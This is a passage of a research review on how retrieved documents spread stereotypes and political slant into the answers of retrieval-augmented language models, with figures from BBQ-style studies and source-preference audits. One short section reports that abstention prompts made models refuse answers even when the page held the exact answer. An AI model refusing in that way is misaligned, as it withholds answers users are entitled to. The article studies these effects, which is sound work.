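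However, the share of stereotyped documents does not reliably predict how biased the answers are when the retriever changes. From the mixed collection, 46% of the sentences BM25 returned were stereotyped, compared with 59% for a dense retriever called Contriever. Yet GPT-3.5's bias score was 17.4 with BM25 and only 9.8 with Contriever. BM25 picks sentences that share words with the question, so the stereotypes it returned may have fitted the questions more closely.

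Adding more documents did not always increase bias. The average bias score of three models rose sharply with the first three documents, then levelled off or fell after about five, as the extra sentences became less relevant.

Some of the bias spread to subjects the documents didn't cover. Qwen-7B-Instruct's score on questions about physical appearance rose from 10.8 to 23.5, although the collection had no category for appearance. For questions about nationality, 68% of the retrieved sentences were about race. Removing stereotypes about one group may therefore not protect it if the retriever returns sentences about another.

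The researchers machine-translated the collection to test Chinese and Japanese. Stereotyped documents raised the average gender score across five models from 9.0 to 31.8 in Chinese and from 1.5 to 11.2 in Japanese. The Japanese age score fell slightly, from 24.6 to 23.8. Translation may have weakened the Japanese test. Native speakers checked a sample and found that 16% of the Japanese sentences had lost their gender pronouns, compared with 2% of the Chinese ones.

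Systems that check their own retrieval did not solve the problem. CRAG discards documents it rates as wrong and searches again. With stereotyped documents, Qwen-7B-Instruct scored 30.0 in CRAG and 24.0 in the ordinary set-up. Self-RAG, which decides when to retrieve and evaluates its own answers, scored 17.6, but it had started lower, at 7.0. A relevance check is unlikely to reject a sentence about female secretaries when the question is about a secretary.

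### Preference training compared with prompting

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the bias with preference training and with prompting. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They used 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. They also tried three versions of prompting. The first puts four worked examples in the prompt. The second replaces the social groups with placeholders, gets a provisional answer and then asks again with an instruction to ignore stereotypes. In the third, GPT-3.5 rewrites the documents as a short neutral summary before the generator reads them.

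The table gives the scores on ambiguous gender questions with stereotyped documents:

| Generator | No remedy | Worked examples | Placeholders | Neutral summary | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.5 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 | not tested |
| Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 9.5 | not tested |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 4.6 | 2.4 | 16.8 | −3.4 | 3.3 |
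| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 14.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 10.1 |

The researchers favour preference training. It lowered the bias score of all three models they trained, while worked examples and placeholders made some models much worse. But neutral summaries also reduced bias in every model tested, and they did more for Qwen-7B-Instruct than preference training did. The summaries remove the stereotype before the text reaches the generator. However, they require an extra model call for every question and may also remove details that the answer needs.

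Preference training lowered Qwen-7B-Instruct's bias mainly by lowering its baseline score. The trained model scored 6.3 without documents, and stereotyped documents added 15.4 points, slightly more than the 14.0 they had added before training.

### How closely the test resembles a real search

Zhang and colleagues' single sentences lack the context a web page might provide. A page about secretaries, for example, might describe the work, pay and training, and perhaps include a photograph of a woman at a desk. About 2,600 of the sentences come from BBQ's own source material, so some may match the questions more closely than a web page would.

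Real rankings also rarely return ten documents with the same slant. The top political documents in Kim and colleagues' tests scored −0.43, or about 70% liberal and 30% conservative if none were neutral. For a tilt of this size, Zhang and colleagues' test of mixtures is a better guide than their all-stereotype collection. At the rate above, raising the share of stereotyped documents from 50% to 70% would add 3 or 4 points, whereas raising it to 100% added 8 or 9 for those two models.

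The prompt probably reduced the effect. It described the documents as "social impressions" and included a warning that they might contain stereotypes and an instruction to focus on the question. A deployed system usually presents web pages as evidence, so its generator would probably follow them more closely.

The questions are also unusual, since few people ask a search engine which of two strangers was the secretary. A model that writes freely can explain in its own words that it doesn't know, rather than choose from a list. But real web pages can also make models more willing to accept stereotypes. In the FairFT experiments, Llama 3 8B agreed with far more stereotyped sentences when it read ordinary web pages. So there is good evidence that slanted documents can bias answers, but Zhang and colleagues' scores are a poor estimate of how much bias a typical search adds.

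### Ideology in articles about COVID-19

Testing with longer documents is more realistic. In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) used about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022. Just over a hundred promoted treatments that health authorities had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine.

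To find ideologies in the articles, the researchers first listed pairs of words that often occur close together. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group the pairs that tend to appear together, and an expert interpreted the groups. The analysis gave five dimensions, each with two ends, and the researchers used three. One end of the first dimension, "disputed treatments", contains articles that endorse hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs. The other end contains articles about the pandemic's effect on mental health, so the two ends are not opposing views.

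Four models answered questions with and without passages from articles at the relevant end of a dimension. The researchers measured how similar the answers were to the five most typical articles at that end, on a scale with a maximum of 1. With retrieval, the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for disputed treatments and from 0.80 to 0.88 for articles that use statistics to make such drugs look effective. It stayed at 0.78 for articles about research ethics.

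Some increase was almost certain because the models were instructed to use only the retrieved passages, and a summary of an article resembles the article whatever its ideology. The text and the table also differ on which comparisons were significant, and the table lists a p-value of 0.043 as not significant at a threshold of 0.05.

The larger problem is that similarity does not show which side an answer takes. "Hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths" and "hydroxychloroquine does not reduce deaths" share nearly all their words. In one example from Salari and colleagues, Google's Gemini, answering without documents, wrote that hydroxychloroquine with the antibiotic azithromycin was not an effective treatment. When the prompt also described an ideology for the answer to reflect, Gemini wrote that the combination had shown promise. Yet prompts describing an ideology lowered Gemini's average similarity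 to the articles on disputed treatments from 0.81 to 0.75. One example may not be typical, but it suggests that answers can move towards a view while becoming less similar to texts that express it.

*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), by Salari, Amamou and colleagues, repeated the comparison at five temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Retrieval raised similarity at all five settings. Telling GPT-4o-mini to stay neutral lowered similarity, mostly in word choice and least in meaning, so a model might drop an article's vocabulary while keeping much of its content. The researchers acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough and that people may need to judge the answers.

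These experiments show that a generator uses content and wording from slanted articles in its answers. They are weaker evidence that the articles change its position. To test that, researchers would need to check whether each answer recommends the drug.

### A document's position in the prompt

Generators often use information at the beginning or end of the prompt better than information in the middle. Zhao and colleagues found that, for some generators, position can also affect how much political slant reaches the answer.

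Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how a passage's position affects factual accuracy. They put one passage containing the answer among four others unlikely to mislead the model, and varied its position. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly when that passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Across the models and settings, position changed accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Misleading passages also had the most effect at the beginning and end.

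The effect largely disappeared with passages from a real retriever. The researchers arranged the top five passages in several ways, including the original order, the reverse order and an order that put the highest-ranked passages in each model's favoured positions. None did significantly better than a random order. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that useful and misleading passages both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top passages to favoured positions gives both kinds more influence, and the gains and losses roughly cancel.

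That explanation may not apply to slant. If the first three pages oppose a higher minimum wage and the last two support it, the pages in the favoured places don't cancel each other out. Order should matter less if the two sides alternate. Cuconasu and colleagues tested only questions with factual answers, so they measured neither case.

Position is also easy to confuse with relevance, because retrievers put the most relevant documents first. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) helps separate the two by estimating how much each document contributed to an answer. When the documents were in ranked order and the prompt mentioned the ranking, all the generators relied more on the first ones. When the researchers shuffled the documents, the contributions were even across positions.

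The generators probably relied on the first documents because these were more relevant, since a strong preference for the first position would have survived the shuffling. The mention of a ranking may also have contributed. If relevance was the main reason, a slanted ranking affects answers mainly by determining which documents reach the prompt, and reordering them afterwards would do little to correct the slant.

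### Relevance and signs of credibility

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether language models judge a page by its references, tone and apparent expertise, as people often do. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on each side. From each page, they took the passage closest in meaning to the question.

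A model then read one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose an answer. The researchers paired each passage with at least five opponents, showed each pair in both orders, and recorded the passage's win rate, the share of trials in which the model sided with it. Unlike the similarity scores in the COVID-19 experiments, this measures which side an answer takes.

Passages closer in meaning to the question had higher win rates for four of the five models, with GPT-4 as the exception. Reading difficulty and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

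To test cause and effect, the researchers had another model edit the passages. Some edits were meant to make a passage more credible by adding scientific references or further information, or by making the tone more objective. Others made its relevance more obvious, for example by adding an opening sentence that said it was about the question. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the credibility edits usually made no difference or lowered them.

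Retrievers tend to rank a page higher if it repeats the user's question, and the generator's answer may then match the page's position more often. Fayyaz and colleagues found the ranking effect for documents that repeat the name in the question. If lobby groups opposed to a higher minimum wage title their pages with common questions, and economists who support it title their papers with technical terms, the answers could lean towards the lobby groups' position even if the papers have better evidence.

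The models in this experiment date from 2023, and the exception for GPT-4 suggests that stronger models may depend less on simple relevance. Some edits meant to add credibility rewrote the whole passage and may have buried the point that made it convincing. The passages came without web addresses or dates, and the researchers did not deliberately add publishers' names. The models gave little weight to credible writing, but the experiment did not test how they treat a well-known publisher's name.

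### The name of the source

Three experiments from 2026 address that question by changing the source while the text stays the same.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with fictional facts and fictional sources, so that the models could not rely on anything they had learned. Each model read two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two answers. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources to the tables. For example, if a model gives an answer a 50% probability without sources, and 62% when a newspaper supports it and a private person supports the other answer, its preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points.

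Most models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 models tended to prefer newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The sex and age of a private individual had only weak effects, with most models slightly preferring women and older people.

Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences, so that models chose it over a claim from a more credible source. On the web, dozens of sites copy the same article, and a system that retrieves three copies of a blog post and one government page may treat the copies as extra support. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Removing near-identical pages before the generator reads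 them would be simpler, but it would miss reworded copies.

A model's existing associations with real source names can affect how it judges documents. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, asking which story had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet equally often. Many models strongly favoured some outlets, and those with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more neutral about sources.

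The models were less consistent about popularity than those in Schuster and colleagues' study. When Khan and colleagues replaced an outlet's name with its number of followers, some models favored the larger number and others the smaller. Wording also mattered, since models treated an outlet's age differently from its founding year. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. A large following may help a model choose between two conflicting claims without leading it to rate the source's journalistic standards more highly.

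Khan and colleagues also had models choose among real left, centre and right articles from AllSides. The choices depended largely on the outlets and much less on the content, which may help explain earlier findings that models recommend left-leaning news. Telling models to ignore their source preferences had little effect. Even if a retriever returned equal numbers of articles from each side, the generator could draw mainly on one side because it favours those outlets. An auditor who saw only the answer might wrongly blame the search ranking.

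These choices are still simpler than writing an answer. An outlet's reputation is relevant when a model is asked to pick the story with higher standards, and if the text is identical, the model has little else to judge by. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by having 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers matched results that met the same requirements and rotated their positions, so neither relevance nor order could explain the choices. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, most preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

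They then took matched pairs and swapped the sites' names and addresses without changing the titles or descriptions. Models chose the item with the preferred source's label more often than the other item, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points depending on the model and the task. At the largest gap, the model chose the preferred label about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that ignored it. For academic papers, the gap ranged from 8.8 to 21.4 points.

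The models' preference for certain sites sometimes outweighed evidence in the text, though relying on a good source can be sensible when the text leaves something out. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items from the original search results in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. When a model chose only one of the two, it took the worse item a median of 68% of the time across models and tasks if that item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site. That figure was 2% when the worse item came from an avoided site and the better one from a preferred site. The researchers did not swap the labels in this comparison, so unmeasured differences between the items may explain part of the gap.

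Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices in which the better product was always the right answer. In one version, the better product came from the same shop 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop in 70% to 75% of new pairs in which the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models chose evenly. So training can create a bias towards a source even when the better product is the right answer in every example.

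In the shopping task, some models justified choosing a preferred shop by assuming that its prices were low. Adding the same price to both products weakened the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the shop's web address had nothing to do with the price barely changed their choices. None of these tasks involved news. If political answers work similarly, giving the generator fuller extracts from each article may reduce its reliance on the outlet's name more than telling it to ignore the name would.

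## Whether debiased models become biased again when they retrieve

Developers train most chat models to avoid stereotyped answers, usually by showing them good replies or rewarding the better of two. Some researchers argue that a debiased model gives more stereotyped answers once it reads retrieved documents, even though its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. If they are right, a developer who tests a model without search can't rely on the results after connecting it to the web.

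### The comparison that would show it

To show that retrieval undoes debiasing, researchers need to test a model before and after debiasing, each time with and without retrieved documents. If they test only the debiased model and it gives more stereotyped answers with documents than without, they have shown that retrieval adds bias, but the same documents might add just as much bias to a model that was never debiased.

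As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a bias score of 20 without retrieved documents and 30 with them, and debiasing lowers its score without documents to 5. If the debiased model scores 15 with documents, retrieval adds 10 points both before and after debiasing, and debiasing still lowers the score with documents by 15. If it scores 28, retrieval has cancelled nearly all of the benefit of debiasing.

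Zhang and colleagues' preference training comes close to this design. It lowered Qwen-7B-Instruct's score by 3.7 points without documents and by 2.3 points with stereotyped documents, so the benefit shrank but did not disappear. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so this comparison covers only the last round of training.

A higher bias score can also mean two different things. Without its factor of 100, the BBQ score for ambiguous questions can be split into two parts, the share of questions on which the model names someone and how far those answers lean towards the stereotype:

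$$\text{score}=(1-u)\times\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{counter}}}{n_{\text{stereotyped}}+n_{\text{counter}}}$$

Here $u$ is the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 8 and the counter-stereotyped one to 2. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. If it then answers "unknown" to only 70 questions and splits the other 30 in the same ratio, its score is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The score triples, even though the model still gives the stereotyped answer 80% of the time when it names someone.

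Something similar happened to o4-mini in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Anti-stereotyped sentences cut its lean toward stereotyped answers from about 0.5 to 0.25, but its bias score more than doubled because it named someone far more often.

Researchers call a refusal to answer "abstention". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, uses the term for several behaviours, such as admitting a lack of knowledge, giving several perspectives without choosing one, and declining because a request seems harmful. Abstaining is always correct on BBQ's ambiguous questions, but it may not be in other tests.

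### Collections with more and less unfair text

In *No Free Lunch* (2024, published at EMNLP in 2025), Hu, Guan and colleagues built collections in which 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the documents were unfair. For each question, they gave the five closest documents to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models.

The models answered BBQ questions and continued conversations with people who mentioned, for example, being a Catholic grandmother. They also predicted from a US student's background whether the student had scored high or low in reading on PISA, an international school test. In the unfair PISA documents, every girl had a high score and every boy a low one.

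For most of the models, fairness fell as the share of unfair documents rose, and a 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. But in the BBQ tests, an unfair document was an ambiguous story followed by the stereotyped answer, so it gave the model an example of the mistake that BBQ measures. A web page about secretaries would be less likely to lead a model to guess in this way.

On BBQ and PISA, the Llama models seemed fairer than the GPT models. But they got fewer than half of the BBQ questions right, and random guessing also gives a bias score near zero.

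When all the documents were unfair, the GPT models became slightly less fair on race and sexual orientation and much less fair on religion and age. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have put more effort into reducing the best-known biases. People who screen documents may have the same priorities, so the researchers also combined fair documents about one category with unfair documents about another. GPT-4o became less fair on questions about race when the unfair documents were about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity.

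The pattern was different for GPT-4o mini, and answers about physical appearance and socioeconomic status sometimes became fairer. Zhang and colleagues also found that stereotypes about some groups made answers about others more biased. With eleven categories, there are 110 ways to pair the category of the stereotypes with a different category of answers, and they used at most 100 samples per category, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

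Fairness fell even when none of the retrieved documents were unfair. The GPT models did worse with retrieval than without it on age, socioeconomic status and gender in BBQ, and all four models did worse on PISA. On BBQ, the models chose "unknown" less often and biased answers more often. Hu and colleagues propose that retrieved text makes a model more confident, so it picks a definite answer when it would otherwise have stayed neutral.

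The BBQ result has a simpler explanation. Each fair document was a story with enough evidence to settle the question, followed by the correct answer, which always named a person. After five of these, a model may learn the pattern that the answer is never "unknown". In some of the documents, the correct answer also matches the stereotype, because BBQ deliberately includes such cases. Adding ambiguous stories with "unknown" as the answer would make the experiment a better test of screening.

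Neither explanation applies to PISA, where the model had to answer "low" or "high" and could not abstain. If the girls in the fair documents did read better on average, accurate records would lead a model to predict higher scores for girls. One of the study's measures counts any gap between predictions for girls and boys as unfair, so accurate records could make the model look more biased.

### Wikipedia and open web search

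In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used real searches instead of a prepared collection. They tested GPT-4o mini and four small open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral), each with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. When retrieval was available, the models could either search or answer without searching.

BBQ's stories are invented, so no web page describes them. The researchers therefore turned them into 538 general questions, such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?" Another language model rated each answer from 1 (stereotyped) to 5 (avoids stereotypes and explains why) and judged whether it was a refusal.

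Gemma's refusal rate fell from 96% to 52% with Wikipedia, and to 53% and 46% with two web search tools. The table averages the five models' published results. Higher bias scores are better.

| Set-up | Refusals | Refusals with safety prompt | Bias score | Bias score with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 90% | not tested | 4.38 | not tested |
| Wikipedia | 70% | 82% | 3.13 | 3.40 |
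| Web, first tool | 63% | 76% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| Web, second tool | 65% | 83% | 3.04 | 3.58 |

Yu and colleagues write that broader access is associated with more bias, but the scores for Wikipedia and the web are nearly the same. They were also nearly the same on a second test of 424 requests about discrimination, where the average fell from 3.85 without retrieval to 3.06 with Wikipedia and to 3.12 and 3.03 with the web tools.

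Safety prompts, which told the model to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer for bias afterwards, helped in part. On the first test, they increased refusals and improved bias scores for every model with every search tool. On average, they restored between about half and 70% of the lost refusals, and 20 to 40% of the drop in bias score. On the second test, 14 of 15 bias scores improved, mostly by less than 0.3 points. The researchers list the failure of safety prompts among their main findings, but their own discussion of refusals describes the prompts as a partial remedy, which fits these numbers better.

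### Fewer refusals and more bias

It is less clear how much more stereotyped the answers became. Unlike BBQ's original story, the rewritten question about secretaries has a factual answer, at least for the United States, where most secretaries are women. A model that stops refusing to answer because it has looked this up isn't making a mistake.

Yu and colleagues give their own example, in which the model was asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence. After it was given text from Wikipedia, the model emphasised female victims. The researchers call this answer statistically supported but warn that it could reinforce stereotypes. People can reasonably disagree about whether the answer is biased, but it is a different kind of failure from guessing that a woman is the secretary.

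The rating scale also rewards models for discussing stereotypes. An answer that avoids a stereotype without mentioning the issue gets a 3, so a model's score can fall from 5 to 3 just because its answers become more concise. This can't explain all of the results, because Gemma averaged 2.22 with Wikipedia, and many of its answers must therefore have contained what the judge considered a stereotype.

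Counting refusals is a poor substitute for reading the answers, because systems that refused less often sometimes had better bias scores. When the researchers gave a web-searching system extra tools, such as a calculator and email, its refusals fell from 76% to 66%, but its bias score improved from 3.44 to 3.74 (higher is better). On the discrimination test, safety prompts made GPT-4o mini refuse slightly less often, but its bias scores also rose slightly.

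Yu and colleagues also tested versions of the four open models without their safeguards, but only without retrieval, so the four-way comparison is incomplete. On the first test, Gemma with its safeguards and Wikipedia scored 2.22, well below the 4.39 of the version with neither. Llama and Mistral also scored lower with both than with neither, but Qwen did not. If retrieval only cancelled the safeguards, the score should not fall below that of a model without them, so something else must have lowered it in three of the four models.

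### Where retrieval reduced bias

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that studies such as Hu's and Zhang's used documents of only one or two sentences, while real documents are longer and give more context. They retrieved five passages of about 250 words each, either from Wikipedia articles or from a sample of ordinary web pages. Neither collection was chosen for its stereotypes.

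In their main test, Llama 3 8B Instruct filled a blank with one of two words, such as "men" or "women" in a sentence about rescuing people in distress. The score for each sentence is

$$\text{bias}=\max\{0,\ \log P(s)-\log P(a)\}$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of the stereotyped word and $P(a)$ that of the other one. If the logarithms are natural, a score of 2.72 means that the stereotyped word is about 15 times as likely. Sentences where the model prefers the other word count as zero.

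| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 2.72 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Web pages | 2.31 | 3.53 |

Retrieval lowered bias in nine of ten categories, all except socioeconomic status. It also lowered bias on two other tests, in which the model continued a sentence or replied to a message. But when the researchers asked the model to reason step by step before answering, retrieval raised bias. They suggest that diverse documents weaken the model's stereotypes, while reasoning lets it generate justifications for them.

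Both changes in the table could also partly reflect confidence, because the formula can give a model a higher score for being more confident even if it picks the stereotyped word no more often. Suppose a model favors the stereotyped word by 2 in one sentence and the other word by 2 in another. Its average score is (2 + 0)/2, or 1. If both margins double, the average is (4 + 0)/2, or 2, although the model still picks the stereotyped word half the time. Reasoning tends to make a model more confident in its answer, and unrelated passages may make it less confident.

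Retrieval made Mistral 7B slightly worse on the fill-in test, where its score rose from 1.41 without retrieval to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web pages. Unlike the Llama model, this version of Mistral had no instruction tuning. So the debiased model, Llama, improved with retrieval while the other did not, which is the opposite of what we would expect if retrieval made debiased models biased again. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in many other ways and Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment only once.

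These results don't necessarily contradict Hu and Yu's. The fill-in test offers only two words and scores their probabilities, so a model can't score worse by abstaining less. If ordinary documents mainly make models more willing to answer, bias scores would rise on BBQ but not on the fill-in test. The type of document matters too. In the FairFT experiments, the same Llama model agreed with many more stereotyped sentences after it read web pages, but the retriever had searched for pages similar to those sentences.

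### Stereotypes, abstention or a gap in training

A debiased model's bias score might rise with retrieval for at least three reasons. The documents may contain stereotypes that the model repeats. Any document, even one without stereotypes, may make the model less likely to abstain. Or developers may have trained the model only on prompts without retrieved text, so that the debiasing doesn't carry over to prompts that include it.

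The best evidence that stereotypes in the documents matter comes from experiments in which the model always reads documents and only their slant changes. The rising scores in Hu's and Zhang's mixed collections come from such experiments. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce bias on gender and politics by choosing mixtures of documents that their linear model predicted would give unbiased answers. They tested these mixtures in four generators, and the answers were less biased than with ordinary retrieval, including on a second set of political questions. Both systems read documents, so the presence of documents can't explain the difference.

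Yu's results fit less well with the explanation that stereotypes in the documents cause the bias. Scores were almost the same with the open web as with Wikipedia, although the open web presumably contains more stereotypes. Yu and colleagues also gave Llama either a single Wikipedia document or the results of up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents per round. Most of the fall in refusals and scores had already occurred with the single document. A more accurate search method, which found 50% of the relevant documents on a separate test instead of 17%, did not make the answers more biased.

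A more direct test found that adding a document can increase abstention, although the previous result seems to suggest that any document reduces it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, asked three small models which disease a drug treats, and always offered "not enough information" as an answer. Compared with no page, a page about the drug that did not mention the disease raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, and a page that named only the broader family of diseases raised it by 14.7 points. A page of the second kind might say that a drug treats hyperlipidemia (high levels of fats in the blood) when the question asks for a specific inherited form.

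The researchers also edited pages that named the right disease. Models abstained 17.4 points less often when the disease's name was replaced with the name of its broader family than when the sentence was deleted. So models guess more when they have partial evidence than when they have none. A page saying that most secretaries are women may have a similar effect on the board meeting question, because it seems relevant but doesn't identify the secretary.

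But models abstained more often even with the partly relevant pages than with no page, so this effect alone can't explain why "unknown" answers fell in Hu's experiment. The definite answers in Hu's documents are a better explanation. Rayeed and colleagues also did not test for stereotypes, and models may respond differently to a question about an unfamiliar drug than to one about women.

Other evidence also suggests the content of documents matters. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions that have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The models correctly abstained on about 54% of these questions without search and 48% with it. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B. The abstention rates of the other eight fell by an average of only 2.5 points.

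When all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, the models correctly abstained on less than 20% of unanswerable questions. When all the documents indicated that there was no answer, the models abstained on about 90% or more. This was not a controlled experiment, and some questions may be so obviously unanswerable that the models would abstain whatever they read. But documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22% of those retrieved, since few people write pages to say that something is unknown.

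The instructions that come with the documents may matter as much as the documents. Yu and colleagues suggest that telling a model to search and summarise leads it to treat every question as a research task. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) shows that models are sensitive to such framing. With the same neutral evidence, a confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention by 32 points, while a user insisting on a claim raised abstention by 41 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss, perhaps because the model could not confirm the claim. Yu's comparison added instructions and documents together, so we can't tell which of them changed the answers.

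The evidence for a gap in training is weaker. Stereotyped documents added about as much to Qwen's bias score after Zhang's preference training as before it, as one would expect if the model had learned nothing about handling documents from the training dialogues. A better test would repeat the training with retrieved text in the prompts. If documents then added much less bias, a gap in training would be a good explanation, and including retrieved text in training would be a possible remedy.

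To separate the three explanations, a study would need to compare irrelevant documents, neutral documents about the topic, and documents containing stereotypes or their opposites, all of the same length and with the same instructions. If irrelevant documents made "unknown" answers less common, the presence of text would be part of the cause. If only stereotyped documents made the remaining answers lean further toward stereotypes, the model would be repeating what it read. Giving the same documents to the model from before debiasing would show whether the training had lost its effect or the documents had added to the bias.

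### Summaries and safety prompts

Since the content of the documents seems to matter, one remedy is to change the text before the model reads it. Hu and colleagues compared four common additions to a RAG system. Keyword search and reranking made little difference, and adding generated text to the query helped slightly. Having GPT-3.5 summarise the documents helped most, even though they requested only a concise summary and did not mention bias in the prompt.

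They tested this only on the conversation task, with collections of entirely toxic text, and measured the toxicity of the replies. A summary naturally leaves out insults, but it might well keep a claim like "the woman is the secretary", which reads like an ordinary fact. Zhang's neutral summaries did lower BBQ scores in every model the researchers tried, so summaries can probably reduce stereotypes too, at least when the prompt includes an instruction to be neutral.

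Prompts take less effort, and they work better for abstention than Yu's main findings suggest. Xie and colleagues tested three kinds on six models: an instruction that abstaining is allowed, examples of good abstentions, and a step in which the model first judges whether the question has an answer. Correct abstention rose from 50% to between 60% and 63%, compared with roughly 52% for the same models without search. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than 2 points. Adding ten documents per question stating that the question had no answer raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the retriever ranked them too low.

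Such prompts can also make a model too cautious. When Rayeed and colleagues told models not to answer if a page named only a broad category, abstention rose by 15 points on those pages. It also rose by 9 points on pages that contained the exact answer, where the share of correct answers fell by 6 points. For stereotypes, the equivalent mistake would be refusing to say who the secretary was after reading that the man took the notes. BBQ's questions with enough evidence would reveal this mistake, but none of the rewritten questions in Yu's study provide enough evidence to answer.

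### Larger and newer models

Most of the models in these bias studies are small or old. Yu and colleagues checked the effect of size by testing four versions of Gemma 3 on their rewritten BBQ questions:

| Gemma 3 parameters | Refusals alone | Refusals with Wikipedia | Bias score alone | Bias score with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 94% | 37% | 4.85 | 1.96 |
| 4 billion | 97% | 57% | 4.90 | 2.31 |
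| 12 billion | 97% | 63% | 4.86 | 2.47 |
| 27 billion | 96% | 73% | 4.88 | 2.84 |

Without retrieval, model size made almost no difference. With Wikipedia, larger models did better, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, still lost about 2 points. That model is small by current standards, and the trend suggests that much larger ones would lose less. The researchers also tested Operator, a web-browsing product that OpenAI offered in 2025. Operator refused 42% of the questions and scored 2.71, while a model without tools refused 92% and scored 4.37. Search may not explain the difference, because Operator had its own model and instructions.

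OpenAI tested its models on the original BBQ. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking scored about the same as the older o3 on ambiguous questions and slightly lower on those with enough evidence to answer. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, scored about the same as o3 on the ambiguous ones. These results are reassuring about BBQ but provide little evidence about retrieval, because a search for two invented people who were late for a meeting is unlikely to find anything useful.

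Models from 2026 differ so much in how often they abstain that results from one may not apply to another. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, ChatGPT Astra 63%, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and the Gemini models about 6%. When the researchers removed the correct answer, abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points.

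If these habits carry over to questions about people, retrieval could affect the models quite differently. A model that almost never abstains already answers nearly every question, so documents could raise its bias score only by changing whom it names. One that abstains on most questions could score much worse after reading even a neutral page, if the page made it start guessing.

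## Audits of the sites that AI search systems cite

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided what the model could read, but deployed AI search systems select pages themselves. How much bias they inherit from ordinary search engines therefore depends partly on how closely their selections follow those engines' rankings. Several teams have studied this by sending the same queries to both kinds of system and comparing the ordinary results with the pages that the AI systems cite.

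### Measuring overlap

Suppose a search for famous athletes returns five pages, an AI answer to the same question cites five, and two pages are in both lists. That makes eight different pages in total. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pages divided by the number of different pages, in this case 2/8, or 0.25:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The score is lower than one might expect for two lists that have 40% of their pages in common. It also ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the first page of each list, then the first two, and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight:

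$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

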